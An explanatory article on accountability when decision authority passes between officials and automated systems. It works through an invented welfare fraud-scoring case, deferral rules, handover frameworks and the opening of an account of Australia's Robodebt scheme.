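# Accountability when authority passes between people and automated systems

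## What a handover of authority is, and what accountability requires

Algorithmic governance is the use of automated systems to make, shape or enforce decisions about people. Governments use software to sort visa applications or pick out welfare claims for investigation, and companies use it to decide who gets a loan, a shift or an account. The systems range from short lists of fixed rules to machine-learning models that estimate risk from past cases. People usually keep some of the work, such as writing the rules, signing the letters or hearing complaints.

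*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes governing *over* digital systems, where a state controls platforms, data and infrastructure, from governing *with* them, where a public body exercises its own authority through software. Handovers of authority belong to the second kind. A handover is a point at which authority over a decision passes between a person and an automated system, in either direction, and one case can contain several.

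In an invented case, a benefits agency runs a system that scores claims for fraud risk from 0 to 1. It scores one claim 0.82. A rule will then suspend payment after 24 hours unless an officer objects. An officer working through a batch of 180 cases has this one open for 11 seconds and approves the suspension. The claimant appeals on day 12.

All of this is ordinary, and it could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Whether anyone is accountable for the suspension depends first on what accountability requires.

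### Accountability as a relationship

In ordinary speech, "accountable" is close to a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, thought this use had left the concept resembling "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later kept both senses, calling the everyday one accountability as a virtue and the relationship accountability as a mechanism.

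The relationship between actor and forum has three steps. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did and, especially after a failure, explains why. The forum then questions the actor, and may challenge the information as well as the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement. Possible consequences include fines, disciplinary measures, a minister's resignation and bad publicity.

Some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough for accountability. Bovens held that there must also be the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise there is only a non-committal supply of information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress.

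Transparency alone fails this definition, since an agency can publish a great deal without facing a single question about it. The critics of Canada's public register of government AI systems who wrote *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) argue that such disclosure risks shifting accountability onto the public without giving people the visibility or the institutions to exercise it. Control falls outside too, unless it works by making someone explain themselves. The benefits agency's 24-hour rule is a control: it gives an officer the chance to block a suspension, and it obliges nobody to justify one. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards, when the claimant appeals and someone has to tell the appeal body why the money stopped. (Officials who expect that question may of course act differently beforehand, as Bovens points out.)

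An actor usually answers to several forums at once, with different demands. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron between agent accountability, which a delegate owes to whoever delegated the power, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing and blame under general moral or legal standards, whether or not any power was delegated. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which two political scientists found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a benefits agency could account to the finance ministry for all the money its fraud system saved, yet be unable to explain to a claimant why she wasn't paid.

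Forums face their own difficulty, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a decision, and those who wrote a policy have often left before anyone sees how it works. He describes four options for a forum, which can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last option morally the most adequate. It is also the hardest to follow, because the forum has to establish who contributed what, and courts often hold the organisation to account to avoid having to do this. In the benefits case, part of the contribution is a number that no person produced by hand.

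### Answerability, responsibility and liability

Answerability is the duty to give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. Responsibility is the connection between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame appropriate. Liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as an order to pay compensation. Accountability includes answerability, the forum's judgement and the possible consequences.

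In practice, a person or agency is often answerable, liable or blameworthy without being all three. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a suspension she never heard of. An agency may pay compensation without explaining to anyone how the suspension happened. A developer who carelessly mislabelled the training data may deserve blame that no forum ever considers.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be accountable for something they are not responsible for. Lechterman describes a prominent view that they cannot. Helen Nissenbaum, in a study of computing that he discusses, held that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Her view fits public administration better, since ministerial responsibility consists largely of answering for other people's conduct.

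Lechterman also reports a proposal from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that software can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This does not meet Bovens's definition. Someone can delete a fraud model to prevent future scores without explaining or justifying the score that preceded this claimant's suspension.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes two sides of answerability. The person answering must be able and willing to reveal the reasons, and the person asking must be entitled to them. Automation can damage either. In the paper's example, a public servant uses rating software to rank job candidates. She is poorly trained and short of time, and management encourages her to use the tool. Asked why she ranked the candidates as she did,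 she can tell the whole truth and still give no satisfactory reason, because she does not know that the software was unsuited to that post. Blaming her would not fix this. An officer with 11 seconds per claim may be in a similar position. The entitlement to reasons can also be too limited, since a rejected employee may have a right to an explanation from the personnel department but not from the manager who created the conditions.

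### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, which law or an organisation's rules give to a named role. A signature usually shows who held that right, but not necessarily who determined the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Their theory concerned organisations in general, but the distinction also applies to software. Effective authority here means the practical power to determine how a case comes out, whoever holds the formal right.

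A person can have the right to make a decision without actually controlling it, mainly because they lack information and time. A manager may have every right to reject a proposal, but if she knows less about it than the person who drafted it and has forty more to review, she will usually sign it.

A handover can therefore move one kind of authority and leave the other in place. When the benefits agency installed its scoring system, it may have left the officers' legal powers unchanged, but the score now determines which claims are selected, and the rule now stops the payments. The reverse also happens. If a legislature, alarmed by automatic suspensions, required an officer to approve each one, the agency could comply by adding an approval button and presenting cases in batches of 180. Formal authority would return to a person, but the outcomes would not change. Engin and colleagues reject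 the assumption that a person's formal presence satisfies accountability, which they find in requirements to keep a "human in the loop". They see a similar problem for regulators, who can order a company to be transparent and still lack the means to tell whether it has complied.

A rough test of effective authority is whether the outcome would have changed if a party had acted differently. The officer's approval made no difference, because payment would have stopped at 24 hours even if the officer had never opened the file. An objection would have changed the outcome, so the officer did hold some power. The 11 seconds spent on the claim, a pace at which the whole batch takes 33 minutes, don't by themselves show whether the officer had a real chance to use it. If the agency set the pace, the officer had little practical chance of finding a reason to object. If the officer set it and could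 have spent an hour on the claim, the officer had effective authority and neglected it.

### Four kinds of handover

Most transfers of authority between people and systems take one of four forms.

1. An organisation gives a system cases to decide. The people who set its rules or thresholds still shape the outcomes in bulk, but nobody looks at an individual case before the outcome takes effect. Formal authority may stay with the organisation all the same.
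2. A system recommends and a person signs. Formal authority stays with the signer. How much effective authority goes to the system depends on whether the signer can depart from the recommendation, and would. Someone who agrees every time may have judged every case or none, and the signatures look identical.
3. A system returns a case to a person, which is called deferral. Its confidence may be low, or a rule may reserve that type of case for people. The right to decide arrives with the file. The practical power to decide well arrives only if the person also gets time, information and some understanding of what the system has already done.
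4. A person stops or reverses a system, which is called an override. Deferral starts with the system, whereas here the person has to notice that something is wrong. Timing matters a great deal: an officer who stops a suspension before it takes effect keeps the claimant paid, while one who reverses it later has a gap to repair.

It is more useful to distinguish these by who can propose, enact or stop the decision at each moment than by how automated they are. This arrangement of powers can be called an authority state. Loi and Spielkamp argue against worrying only about full automation. They doubt that "fully automated" has a clear meaning, because some human agent always controls the automation. They add that a risk score used in criminal justice may deserve more attention than the fully automated translation of company news for a financial newspaper.

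In the benefits case, an officer's silence has the same effect as a signature. The arrangement is therefore closer to a system with power to decide, subject to a person's objection, than to one that recommends a decision for an officer to sign. The appeal on day 12, some ten days after the money stopped, makes a reversal possible.

### What changes when a function changes hands

These handovers happen within a single case. They stem from an earlier change, when the agency replaced one way of finding suspicious claims with another. Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum analysed replacements of this sort in their 2020 chapter *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*. They use *handoff* to mean a transformation in which components of one type replace components of another, as when software takes over a clerk's task. They argue that such a swap affects more than the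 part replaced. The new part works differently and connects differently with the people around it, so the values built into the arrangement and people's duties can shift even though the function has the same name.

Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, put the five elements of the analysis as questions: what the system does, what its human and technical parts are, where they connect, how they act on one another, and why the arrangement changed. Mulligan and Nissenbaum's own example is the mobile phone, where adding passcodes and then biometric checks changed the roles of users and developers and the range of threats to privacy.

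Abdu and colleagues applied the questions to the 2020 United States census. The Census Bureau must by law keep individual answers confidential. Its statisticians used to do this by swapping and suppressing records, and they kept the details secret because anyone who knew them could try to reconstruct the original data. For 2020 the Bureau turned to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures. A parameter called epsilon measures the loss of privacy, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy and less accuracy.

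Working from public documents, Abdu and colleagues found that much had changed even though the function, confidentiality, was ostensibly the same. A few abstract decisions, such as the value of epsilon, replaced many separate expert judgements about particular records and tables. Responsibility for designing the protection passed from statisticians to computer scientists. A mathematical guarantee replaced expert opinion on how much protection there was. The Bureau also published fewer counts unaltered, and population totals for census blocks, the smallest units, were no longer among them. It refused a request from the National Congress of American Indians to leave the state-level figures for tribal areas unaltered.

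That refusal was a policy choice about whose numbers had to be right, made within what looked like an engineering project. The Bureau released source code and six sets of demonstration data and invited comments, but the debate centered on epsilon, which Abdu and colleagues argue narrowed participation to a single visible number. One case cannot prove that every replacement conceals choices like these, but it does show that they can stay hidden even when an agency discloses a great deal.

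The same questions apply to the benefits agency. Suppose its caseworkers once chose which claims to investigate. The function is still to catch fraud, but two things may have changed without anyone intending it. A caseworker needed a reason to suspect a claimant, whereas the officer now needs a reason only to object. And where a suspicion may once have led to a phone call, a high score now leads to a stopped payment, so the claimant has to take the first steps to correct a mistake.

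The screen in front of the officer also matters a good deal. *Through the Handoff Lens* (Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, 2019) examines three models of autonomous vehicle and argues that the interface between person and machine largely determines what the design means for the user's privacy, autonomy and responsibility. A queue of 180 claims is such an interface. Handoff analysis works well for identifying these changes, but it does not establish who must answer for them.

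### Who decided?

On day 12 the claimant wants to know who decided to stop her money. The officer's approval is on file, and the officer had the right to object, but the payment would have stopped without the approval. The system's score of 0.82 is an estimate of risk and doesn't stop a payment by itself. The suspension followed from the 24-hour rule. The officials who wrote that rule never saw her claim, and they could say that they left an officer free to object.

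The agency is the easiest party to name, and an appeal body could hold it to account without tracing anyone's contribution. That might be enough to get the claimant paid, but she would still not know who, if anyone, had judged that her claim looked fraudulent.

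## Rules that decide when authority moves

A trigger is a condition that moves a case from one authority state to another. In the benefits case, the trigger is a 24-hour time limit. If the officer doesn't block the suspension within that time, the payment stops. This trigger is crude because the limit is the same regardless of the system's confidence or the officer's experience. Engineers, computer scientists and management scholars have proposed triggers that take such differences into account.

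### Levels of automation

The earliest schemes ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers but did not specify when the division should change. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles remotely and distinguished degrees of computer autonomy between full human control and full computer control. In the middle of the range, the computer may recommend an action, act once a person approves, or act unless a person vetoes it. In the benefits case, the computer acts unless an officer vetoes the action. If it needed approval instead, the claimant would continue to be paid if the officer never opened the file.

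In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that one part of a task can be highly automated and another only slightly. They divided tasks into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A benefits agency could fully automate the gathering and analysis and still leave the decision to a caseworker.

According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), earlier work had usually assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. Researchers hoped these intermediate levels would keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and perform better when they had to step in. Adaptive automation then made the level variable, shifting tasks between operator and machine during the work, for example when the operator is overloaded or conditions change. For an agency that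 decides cases, a more obvious trigger for a shift is the chance of getting the case wrong.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for passing on a doubtful case comes from C. K. Chow, who set it out in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs c. The model estimates a probability for each possible answer, and p is the highest of them. If the system decides alone it will choose that answer, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Passing the case on costs c. The system should therefore pass it on when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as

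p < 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a penalty of 0.2 for passing a case on. The system decides alone if its best answer has a probability above 0.8, and otherwise passes the case on. It does not need a precise probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same result.

With c at 0.2, the claim that scored 0.82 stays with the system, though only just. At 0.15 the threshold would be 0.85 and an officer would get the claim, without anything about the claimant having changed. The number c is an exchange rate: 0.2 means that the agency counts five referrals as costing as much as one wrong decision. That is a policy choice, and if no senior official makes it, whoever configures the software will. (With two possible answers and c at 0.5 or more, no case ever reaches a person, because the better answer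 always has a probability of at least one half.)

The rule depends on the score being a calibrated probability, meaning that about 82 of every 100 claims scored 0.82 are fraudulent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. The paper also allows the cost of passing on a case to vary, which is realistic because one claim may need a phone call and another a home visit.

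The simple rule also treats all errors alike, which a benefits agency should not do. Suppose the agency considers a wrongful suspension five times as bad as a month of undetected fraud. For a claim with a calibrated fraud score of 0.82, the expected loss is 0.18 × 5, or 0.90, from suspending and 0.82 from continuing to pay. The loss from referral is still 0.2, so the claim should go to the officer, although the simple rule left it with the system.

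Chow's rule also assumes that the officer is always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the rule as the special case in which the second decider predicts perfectly. The cost c accounts for asking a person but not for the chance that the person is wrong.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer drops that assumption. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits David Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018, when they included the human expert's own decisions in the cost that the system tries to minimise. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the resulting rule in full. The system defers when, for the case at hand,

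P(the person is right) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right).

Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer on a claim from someone with irregular self-employed income. The system should keep the claim, despite being unsure, if officers get 65% of such claims right, and send it to them if they get 80% right. Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for deferring would send it to them either way. Subtracting c from the left-hand side accounts for the penalty for asking a person. If the person is never wrong, that side becomes 1 − c, which gives Chow's rule again.

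*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when several experts are available, the best policy sends a case to the expert most likely to be right about it, but only if that expert is more likely to be right than the model.

Developers train the model and the deferral rule on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the person's answer. The training penalty counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. A system trained this way can concentrate on cases that people tend to get wrong and leave others to them, even those it could do moderately well on. If the person has information that the model lacks, a system that defers can make fewer mistakes than even the best possible model would alone.

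A person's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their version of the rule therefore lets the person's chance of being right vary over time and estimates it from recent results. It did better than the standard rule on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. For the officer with 180 claims, a rule like this might send the officer the first 60 and leave the last 60 to the system. That could well reduce errors, but whether a person looked at a claim would then depend partly on its place in the queue.

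For an agency, the harder problem is defining "right". Later tests can often settle whether a patient had pneumonia, but whether a claim was fraudulent may depend on an investigator's conclusion, and nobody investigates most claims. The rule also only minimises errors. If claimants have a right to a decision by a person, that right applies even to the kinds of claim that officers get wrong more often than the software.

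### Dynamic Authority Reversal

Deferral rules route one case at a time. An agency must also decide which arrangement governs a whole class of cases, and when to change it back. The Dynamic Authority Reversal framework attempts to set rules for these decisions. Frimpong, Tawk and Mamuti presented it at a conference in Rome in *Human AI Handovers* (2025), and a longer version, *Human–AI Handovers*, appeared in March 2026 as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The preprint contains ten propositions, including that shifting authority produces better decisions than fixed roles, and that measured triggers work better than arbitrary schedules or operators' discretion. It reports no tests of them and leaves field experiments to future research, but the framework is specific enough to check on paper.

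Its authority states come from a grid of who proposes an action and who puts it into effect:

| | A person enacts | The system enacts unless someone overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| A person proposes | Human-Leader | (empty) |
| The system proposes | Co-Leadership | AI-Leader |
| Either calls a halt | Mutual Override | Mutual Override |

In the Human-Leader state, the system advises, a person makes the decision, and the operator is accountable. The person must actively approve, change or reject any recommendation, and a one-click confirmation after the system has acted does not count.

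In the AI-Leader state, the system acts unless a person overrides it within a set time. A designated human monitor watches for exceptions and must have enough information to notice them. A named human owner is ultimately responsible. This state is closest to the 24-hour rule, but *Human–AI Handovers* recommends it in public administration only for low-stakes work such as scheduling, and recommends leaving benefit denials to a person.

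Co-Leadership requires both parties to contribute under a written procedure. In the preprint's example, a caseworker's observations and a risk score each have a fixed weight in a family's service plan. Both parties share accountability, and the procedure sets out the division of labour.

Mutual Override is an emergency stop that lets either the person or the system halt the process, and nothing takes effect until someone resolves the problem. Whichever party calls the halt takes responsibility for it, though a person remains ultimately accountable. Assigning responsibility this way makes sense for an officer, but a system can't be held to account for calling a halt.

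The definitions do not quite match the grid. Under the Human-Leader definition, the person may be approving or rejecting the system's recommendation, but the grid classes a system that proposes and a person who enacts as Co-Leadership. The most common arrangement in administration, in which software recommends and an official signs, could therefore fall under either heading. The operator would be accountable under Human-Leader, whereas accountability would be shared under Co-Leadership. Neither definition covers an official who signs without reading the recommendation.

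### Triggers, bands and timers

Four kinds of trigger move a case or a class of cases between these states.

The data superiority rule moves authority towards the system once the system has outperformed a baseline, such as people working alone or an earlier model, by a set margin for long enough. The preprint suggests a margin of 0.05, sustained for 100 consecutive decisions or 24 hours. The measure might be accuracy or a more technical metric.

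The trigger for contextual judgement works in the other direction, returning a case to a person when the model is too uncertain or the case is too unlike its training data. It resembles Chow's rule and shares its weakness, since a case that makes the model uncertain may also be hard for people. *Human–AI Handovers* acknowledges this and advises organisations to check that these cases benefit from a person's decision. Learning to defer builds that check into the rule.

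A risk trigger halts the process or returns the case to a person when the possible harm exceeds a limit. The limit can be absolute, such as a set probability of death, or relative, such as the top 1% of past risk scores.

The ethics trigger also passes a case to a person when the case involves a listed constraint, such as a statutory requirement or a professional code. An organisation can apply the trigger through fixed flags, human annotation or a trained classifier. With a classifier, a second piece of software would decide whether the first must give up the case. If the classifier failed to flag a case, that case would not reach the person meant to protect the claimant's rights.

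With a single threshold, authority could switch back and forth whenever performance hovers near it. To avoid this, the framework uses hysteresis, a technique from control engineering that also keeps thermostats from switching on and off every few seconds. The system takes the lead when its advantage over the baseline reaches +0.07 and gives it up only when the advantage falls to +0.03. At +0.05, either party might be in charge, depending on which threshold was crossed last. Two claimants with identical files and the same measured advantage could therefore have their claims decided under different authority, and an agency could explain the difference only from the history of the measurements. A wider gap between the thresholds makes changes of authority rarer but delays those that should happen.

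Safe-exit timers limit how long a state can last before a person has to review it. A hospital might require a review within 24 hours for admitted patients, and a benefits agency might tie the timer to a 30-day statutory deadline. A system with a timer still needs an intervention window, which is the time in which a person can stop a decision before it takes effect. If payments stop after one day and the review comes after 30, the reviewer can only repair the damage.

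A committee sets all these numbers, settles disputes about whether a trigger fired correctly and recalibrates the thresholds, perhaps every quarter. For a public agency, *Human–AI Handovers* recommends including frontline workers, lawyers, civil-liberties advocates and community representatives. It acknowledges that thresholds allocate power, since a low margin for data superiority favours the system and the people who promote it. The committee would document its decisions, undergo internal audits and, in a public agency, be subject to freedom-of-information requests. Its members would hold much of the real authority over claims they never saw. A claimant could find out what threshold they had set, but internal auditors answer to the agency, and the framework gives her no hearing where the committee must defend its choice.

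In the preprint's worked example, an invented radiology department screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. At first, a radiologist makes every diagnosis and can consult the system's findings. An audit of 500 cases then shows that the system is 8% more accurate than the radiologists when its confidence is above 0.95. Cases above that threshold move to the AI-Leader state, where the system's diagnosis is recorded unless a radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. Later, the system diagnoses an X-ray with a confidence of 0.97, but the patient has a history of atypical presentations. A detector for unusual cases suspends the diagnosis, and the radiologist takes that case back.

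The detector matters in that case because the model's confidence was high, at 0.97, and a rule based on confidence alone would have left the X-ray with the system.

### How often chance would hand over authority

Suppose the system and the officers each get 90% of decisions right, and each makes 100 independent decisions. The standard error of each measured accuracy is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100, or 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between them is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A 7-point lead is about 1.65 standard errors, so by the normal approximation the system would lead by at least 7 points by luck in about 1 in 20 such comparisons.

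An agency that checks 20 separate windows has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one false lead of this size. The 4-point hysteresis band doesn't help much either, because it is narrower than one standard error. If a false lead put the system in charge, the next independent window would show a lead of 3 points or less about three times in four, and authority would go straight back, provided anyone could still measure the lead.

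The preprint's numbers are only illustrations, to be calibrated locally, but it doesn't specify how many decisions go into each measurement. A lead computed over a long history that then persisted for another 100 decisions would be far more convincing. Comparing both parties on the same cases would also help, because some of the luck in the mix of cases would cancel out. The radiology example is stronger, since with 500 independent decisions each, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and an 8-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. For a small office, the alternative of 24 hours is worse than 100 decisions, because at 20 cases a day the standard error is about 9.5 points. The margin should therefore depend on the number of decisions behind it.

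### The missing evidence for taking authority back

To apply the exit threshold, an agency has to know how much better the system currently is than people. Before the handover, officers decided claims themselves, and the agency could compare their decisions with the system's scores. Afterwards, officers only monitor the system, so the agency no longer has an independent judgement on each claim to compare with the system's answer. An officer's decision not to override that answer isn't a substitute, because the officer has already seen it and may not have examined the claim.

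The agency could keep using the officers' old accuracy figure, but *Human–AI Handovers* warns that baselines may shift. The mix of claims changes, and officers who seldom decide claims may get worse at it. The agency could instead use an earlier model as the baseline, since software can keep scoring every claim in the background. That comparison would show whether the new model still beats the old one, but not whether people should take the work back.

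Research on deferral has related gaps in its data. Mou and colleagues can observe whether a person was right only on the cases the system passed on, and between those cases their model carries the last observed result forward. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) estimates a language model's accuracy from human feedback that arrives late and covers only selected cases. If nobody checks the cases the system keeps, any comparison between the person's accuracy and the system's relies on guesses about both.

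The remedy is blind double review, an expensive process in which the agency sends a random sample of claims to officers who can't see the system's answer and then has someone establish the correct answer for each. At a sampling rate of 5%, the agency needs 2,000 claims to obtain 100 blind judgements, which the calculation above showed to be too few, and 10,000 claims to obtain 500. The preprint's minimum list of data to log includes the current state, the thresholds and each approval or override, but no blind judgements. Without them, the agency can apply the rule for giving the system authority but not the rule for taking it away. The other triggers and the timers would still work, though a reviewer prompted by a timer would also lack this evidence.

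### When a person proposes and a system enacts

*Human–AI Handovers* covers only three of the four combinations of who proposes and who enacts. Its grid has no state for a person proposing and the system enacting. The fourth state, Mutual Override, comes from an extra row for halts, although the paper presents all four states as the logically distinct combinations of proposing and enacting.

The missing combination, in which a person decides and an automated system carries out the decision, is common. A caseworker ticks "suspend pending inquiry" and the payment software suspends the payments. Officials write a rule in advance, such as the 24-hour rule, and a system applies it to thousands of people. AI agents that carry out a person's instructions are another example.

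Counting all this as Human-Leader, with the software as a mere tool, works when the system has no latitude, as when it transfers exactly the sum an officer typed, but not when the instruction leaves something open. The caseworker who ticked the box may not know that the software will also freeze a housing payment linked to the same household. She proposed a suspension, but the system determined how far it went. Calling her the leader would make her accountable for a consequence she neither chose nor saw, but the grid has no other way to describe what happened.

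### Authority in transit

*World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) presents a freight logistics scheme that is narrower than Dynamic Authority Reversal but treats the moment of transfer more carefully. It covers sites where autonomous vehicles work alongside conveyors and manually operated machines under a central control system. Authority passes between the central system and a vehicle, so no person receives it. The guiding idea is that whichever of the two has the better current picture of the situation should decide.

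Each trigger in their table specifies which way authority moves and a measurable condition for moving it. The vehicle takes over when it comes within a set distance of its target, when its sensor readings differ from the central picture by more than a set amount, when the target is a manual or semi-automated machine, or when the central data are too old. Authority returns when the vehicle has finished or detects a deadlock. Defining the return this way avoids part of the exit problem, because nobody has to measure which party is better before authority goes back.

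The age of the data would also be a useful trigger for a benefits agency. If a claimant has just sent in new payslips and the system is still using three-month-old employer records, the officer who has the payslips should decide the claim, however accurate the system was on the past 100 claims.

Markaj and colleagues also treat "in transition" as a separate condition. After one party releases authority, there may be nobody in charge until the other takes it up, so the receiver has to acknowledge each transfer. *Human–AI Handovers* measures how long a change of state takes, with the aim of shortening it, but doesn't assign authority to anyone in the meantime. Suppose the system returns a claim to the officer's queue at six on a Friday evening. Under the 24-hour rule, payment would stop on Saturday, before anyone had opened the file. If the agency required an acknowledgement first, payment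 would continue until an officer accepted the claim. But an acknowledgement can be as perfunctory as an approval, and it proves only that someone knows the claim has arrived.

The evidence is a single simulated scenario. Two vehicles head for a transfer point that the central system wrongly treats as ready. Under fixed central control, both commit and the site is deadlocked at 12 seconds. With the new rules, the first vehicle takes authority at 7 seconds, its sensor data corrects the central system's error, the second vehicle waits, and both transfers succeed. Markaj and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and call calibrating them the main open problem.

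### Movement without a trigger

States and triggers suit software, which needs a definite next step. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues that discrete categories misdescribe how authority moves, because it usually moves gradually. Her framework, which she revised in March 2026, places each use of a system on three continuous scales: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human involvement) and accountability configuration (who answers for the outcome).

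A system can be far along one scale and not another. Engin's example is fraud detection in finance, where many institutions let the software run mostly on its own but tightly limit what it may decide. A system can also move back along a scale. Several large online platforms gave most content moderation to software, then brought people back after false positives damaged trust. Hospitals often scaled back automated sepsis alerts when staff grew tired of them. The public's reaction decided the change on the platforms, and neither change was decided by an accuracy margin.

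Engin marks thresholds on the scales where the old form of oversight stops being adequate. One lies between checking every output and checking a sample, which a tax authority crosses when it can no longer review each determination. Others come when people trust a system for its results because they cannot follow its reasoning, when it moves from informing decisions to making them, and when several systems begin to interact. Engin gives no numerical values for these thresholds, and acknowledges that authority, autonomy and accountability have no simple measurements and that nobody has yet validated the framework by following real deployments over time.

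The scales are therefore better than the four states at describing an official who signs nearly everything, since she can be anywhere between deciding and rubber-stamping. They are less useful to an appeal body, which has to decide whether a particular person had authority over a particular claim. The third scale is also a problem because it allows accountability itself to be distributed across human and AI components. Software cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense, so nobody answers for whatever share it is given.

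Even without numbers, the scales can show changes that a trigger would miss. Suppose the benefits agency raises the officer's batch from 60 claims to 180. The officer now has a third as much time per claim to find a reason to object, so effective authority moves towards the system even though no accuracy margin has been reached and no timer has run out.

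## How systems acquire authority in practice

When the benefits agency raised the officer's batch from 60 claims to 180, it was making a decision about workloads, but the change also gave the software more power over claimants without anyone deciding that it should. Systems often gain effective authority this way, as a side effect of a choice about cost, staffing or purchasing, so there may be no document approving the transfer.

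A system can acquire authority without recommending an outcome. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, covers systems that guide an official through the relevant facts and law or automate part of the fact-finding.

### Authority that nobody meant to give away

The simplest way for a system to acquire authority is through a default such as the 24-hour rule, which settles every case in which nobody objects. The rule's power depends on how often people respond, which an organisation can change without rewriting the rule, for instance by making itself harder to reach.

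A government can set a threshold when it buys software, before any official has seen a case. Suppose a tender requires software that refers no more than 2% of claims to officers, because that is all they have time for. With 50,000 claims a month, officers get the 1,000 most doubtful, and the software decides the rest, however doubtful they are. Like the penalty c in Chow's rule, the 2% limit determines which cases go to a person. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that governments formally delegate public authority to a system's design when they buy it, and that vendors should have to demonstrate the limits on a system before they win the contract. His main example is an invented city, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

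A system's advice can become the decision in practice without any change in the rules. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an article from a London business school, describes a recruitment team that uses software to rank candidates "for convenience" and later finds that managers have stopped challenging the order. In a second example, staff rarely grant exceptions to an automated supplier score because the human route is slow. The article cites no evidence for either example, but the second suggests a cause other than automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Even a sceptical official will usually accept an output with one click if rejecting it means writing a memo.

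The remaining route is a reversed burden of proof. An agency that wants money back normally has to show that the person owes it. If it may instead rely on its system's figure until the person disproves it, the figure stands whenever evidence is missing. This goes further than a default, which settles only the cases of people who don't reply, because it also settles the cases of people who reply but can't prove their point. Australia's Robodebt scheme used both a default and a reversed burden.

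### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran it, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised on policy and law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, published its findings in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

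For years DHS had compared the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office, and had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the size of the discrepancy and the likelihood of an overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

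Under Robodebt, the tax data became the evidence. The system prompted recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, failed to explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It raised a debt wherever the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit.

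The law, however, based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no earnings. Her employer reports $13,000, which the system averages to $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600, and a 10% penalty brings the demand to $2,860, although she owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

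None of this required artificial intelligence. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a set of business rules that could not depart from specified actions.

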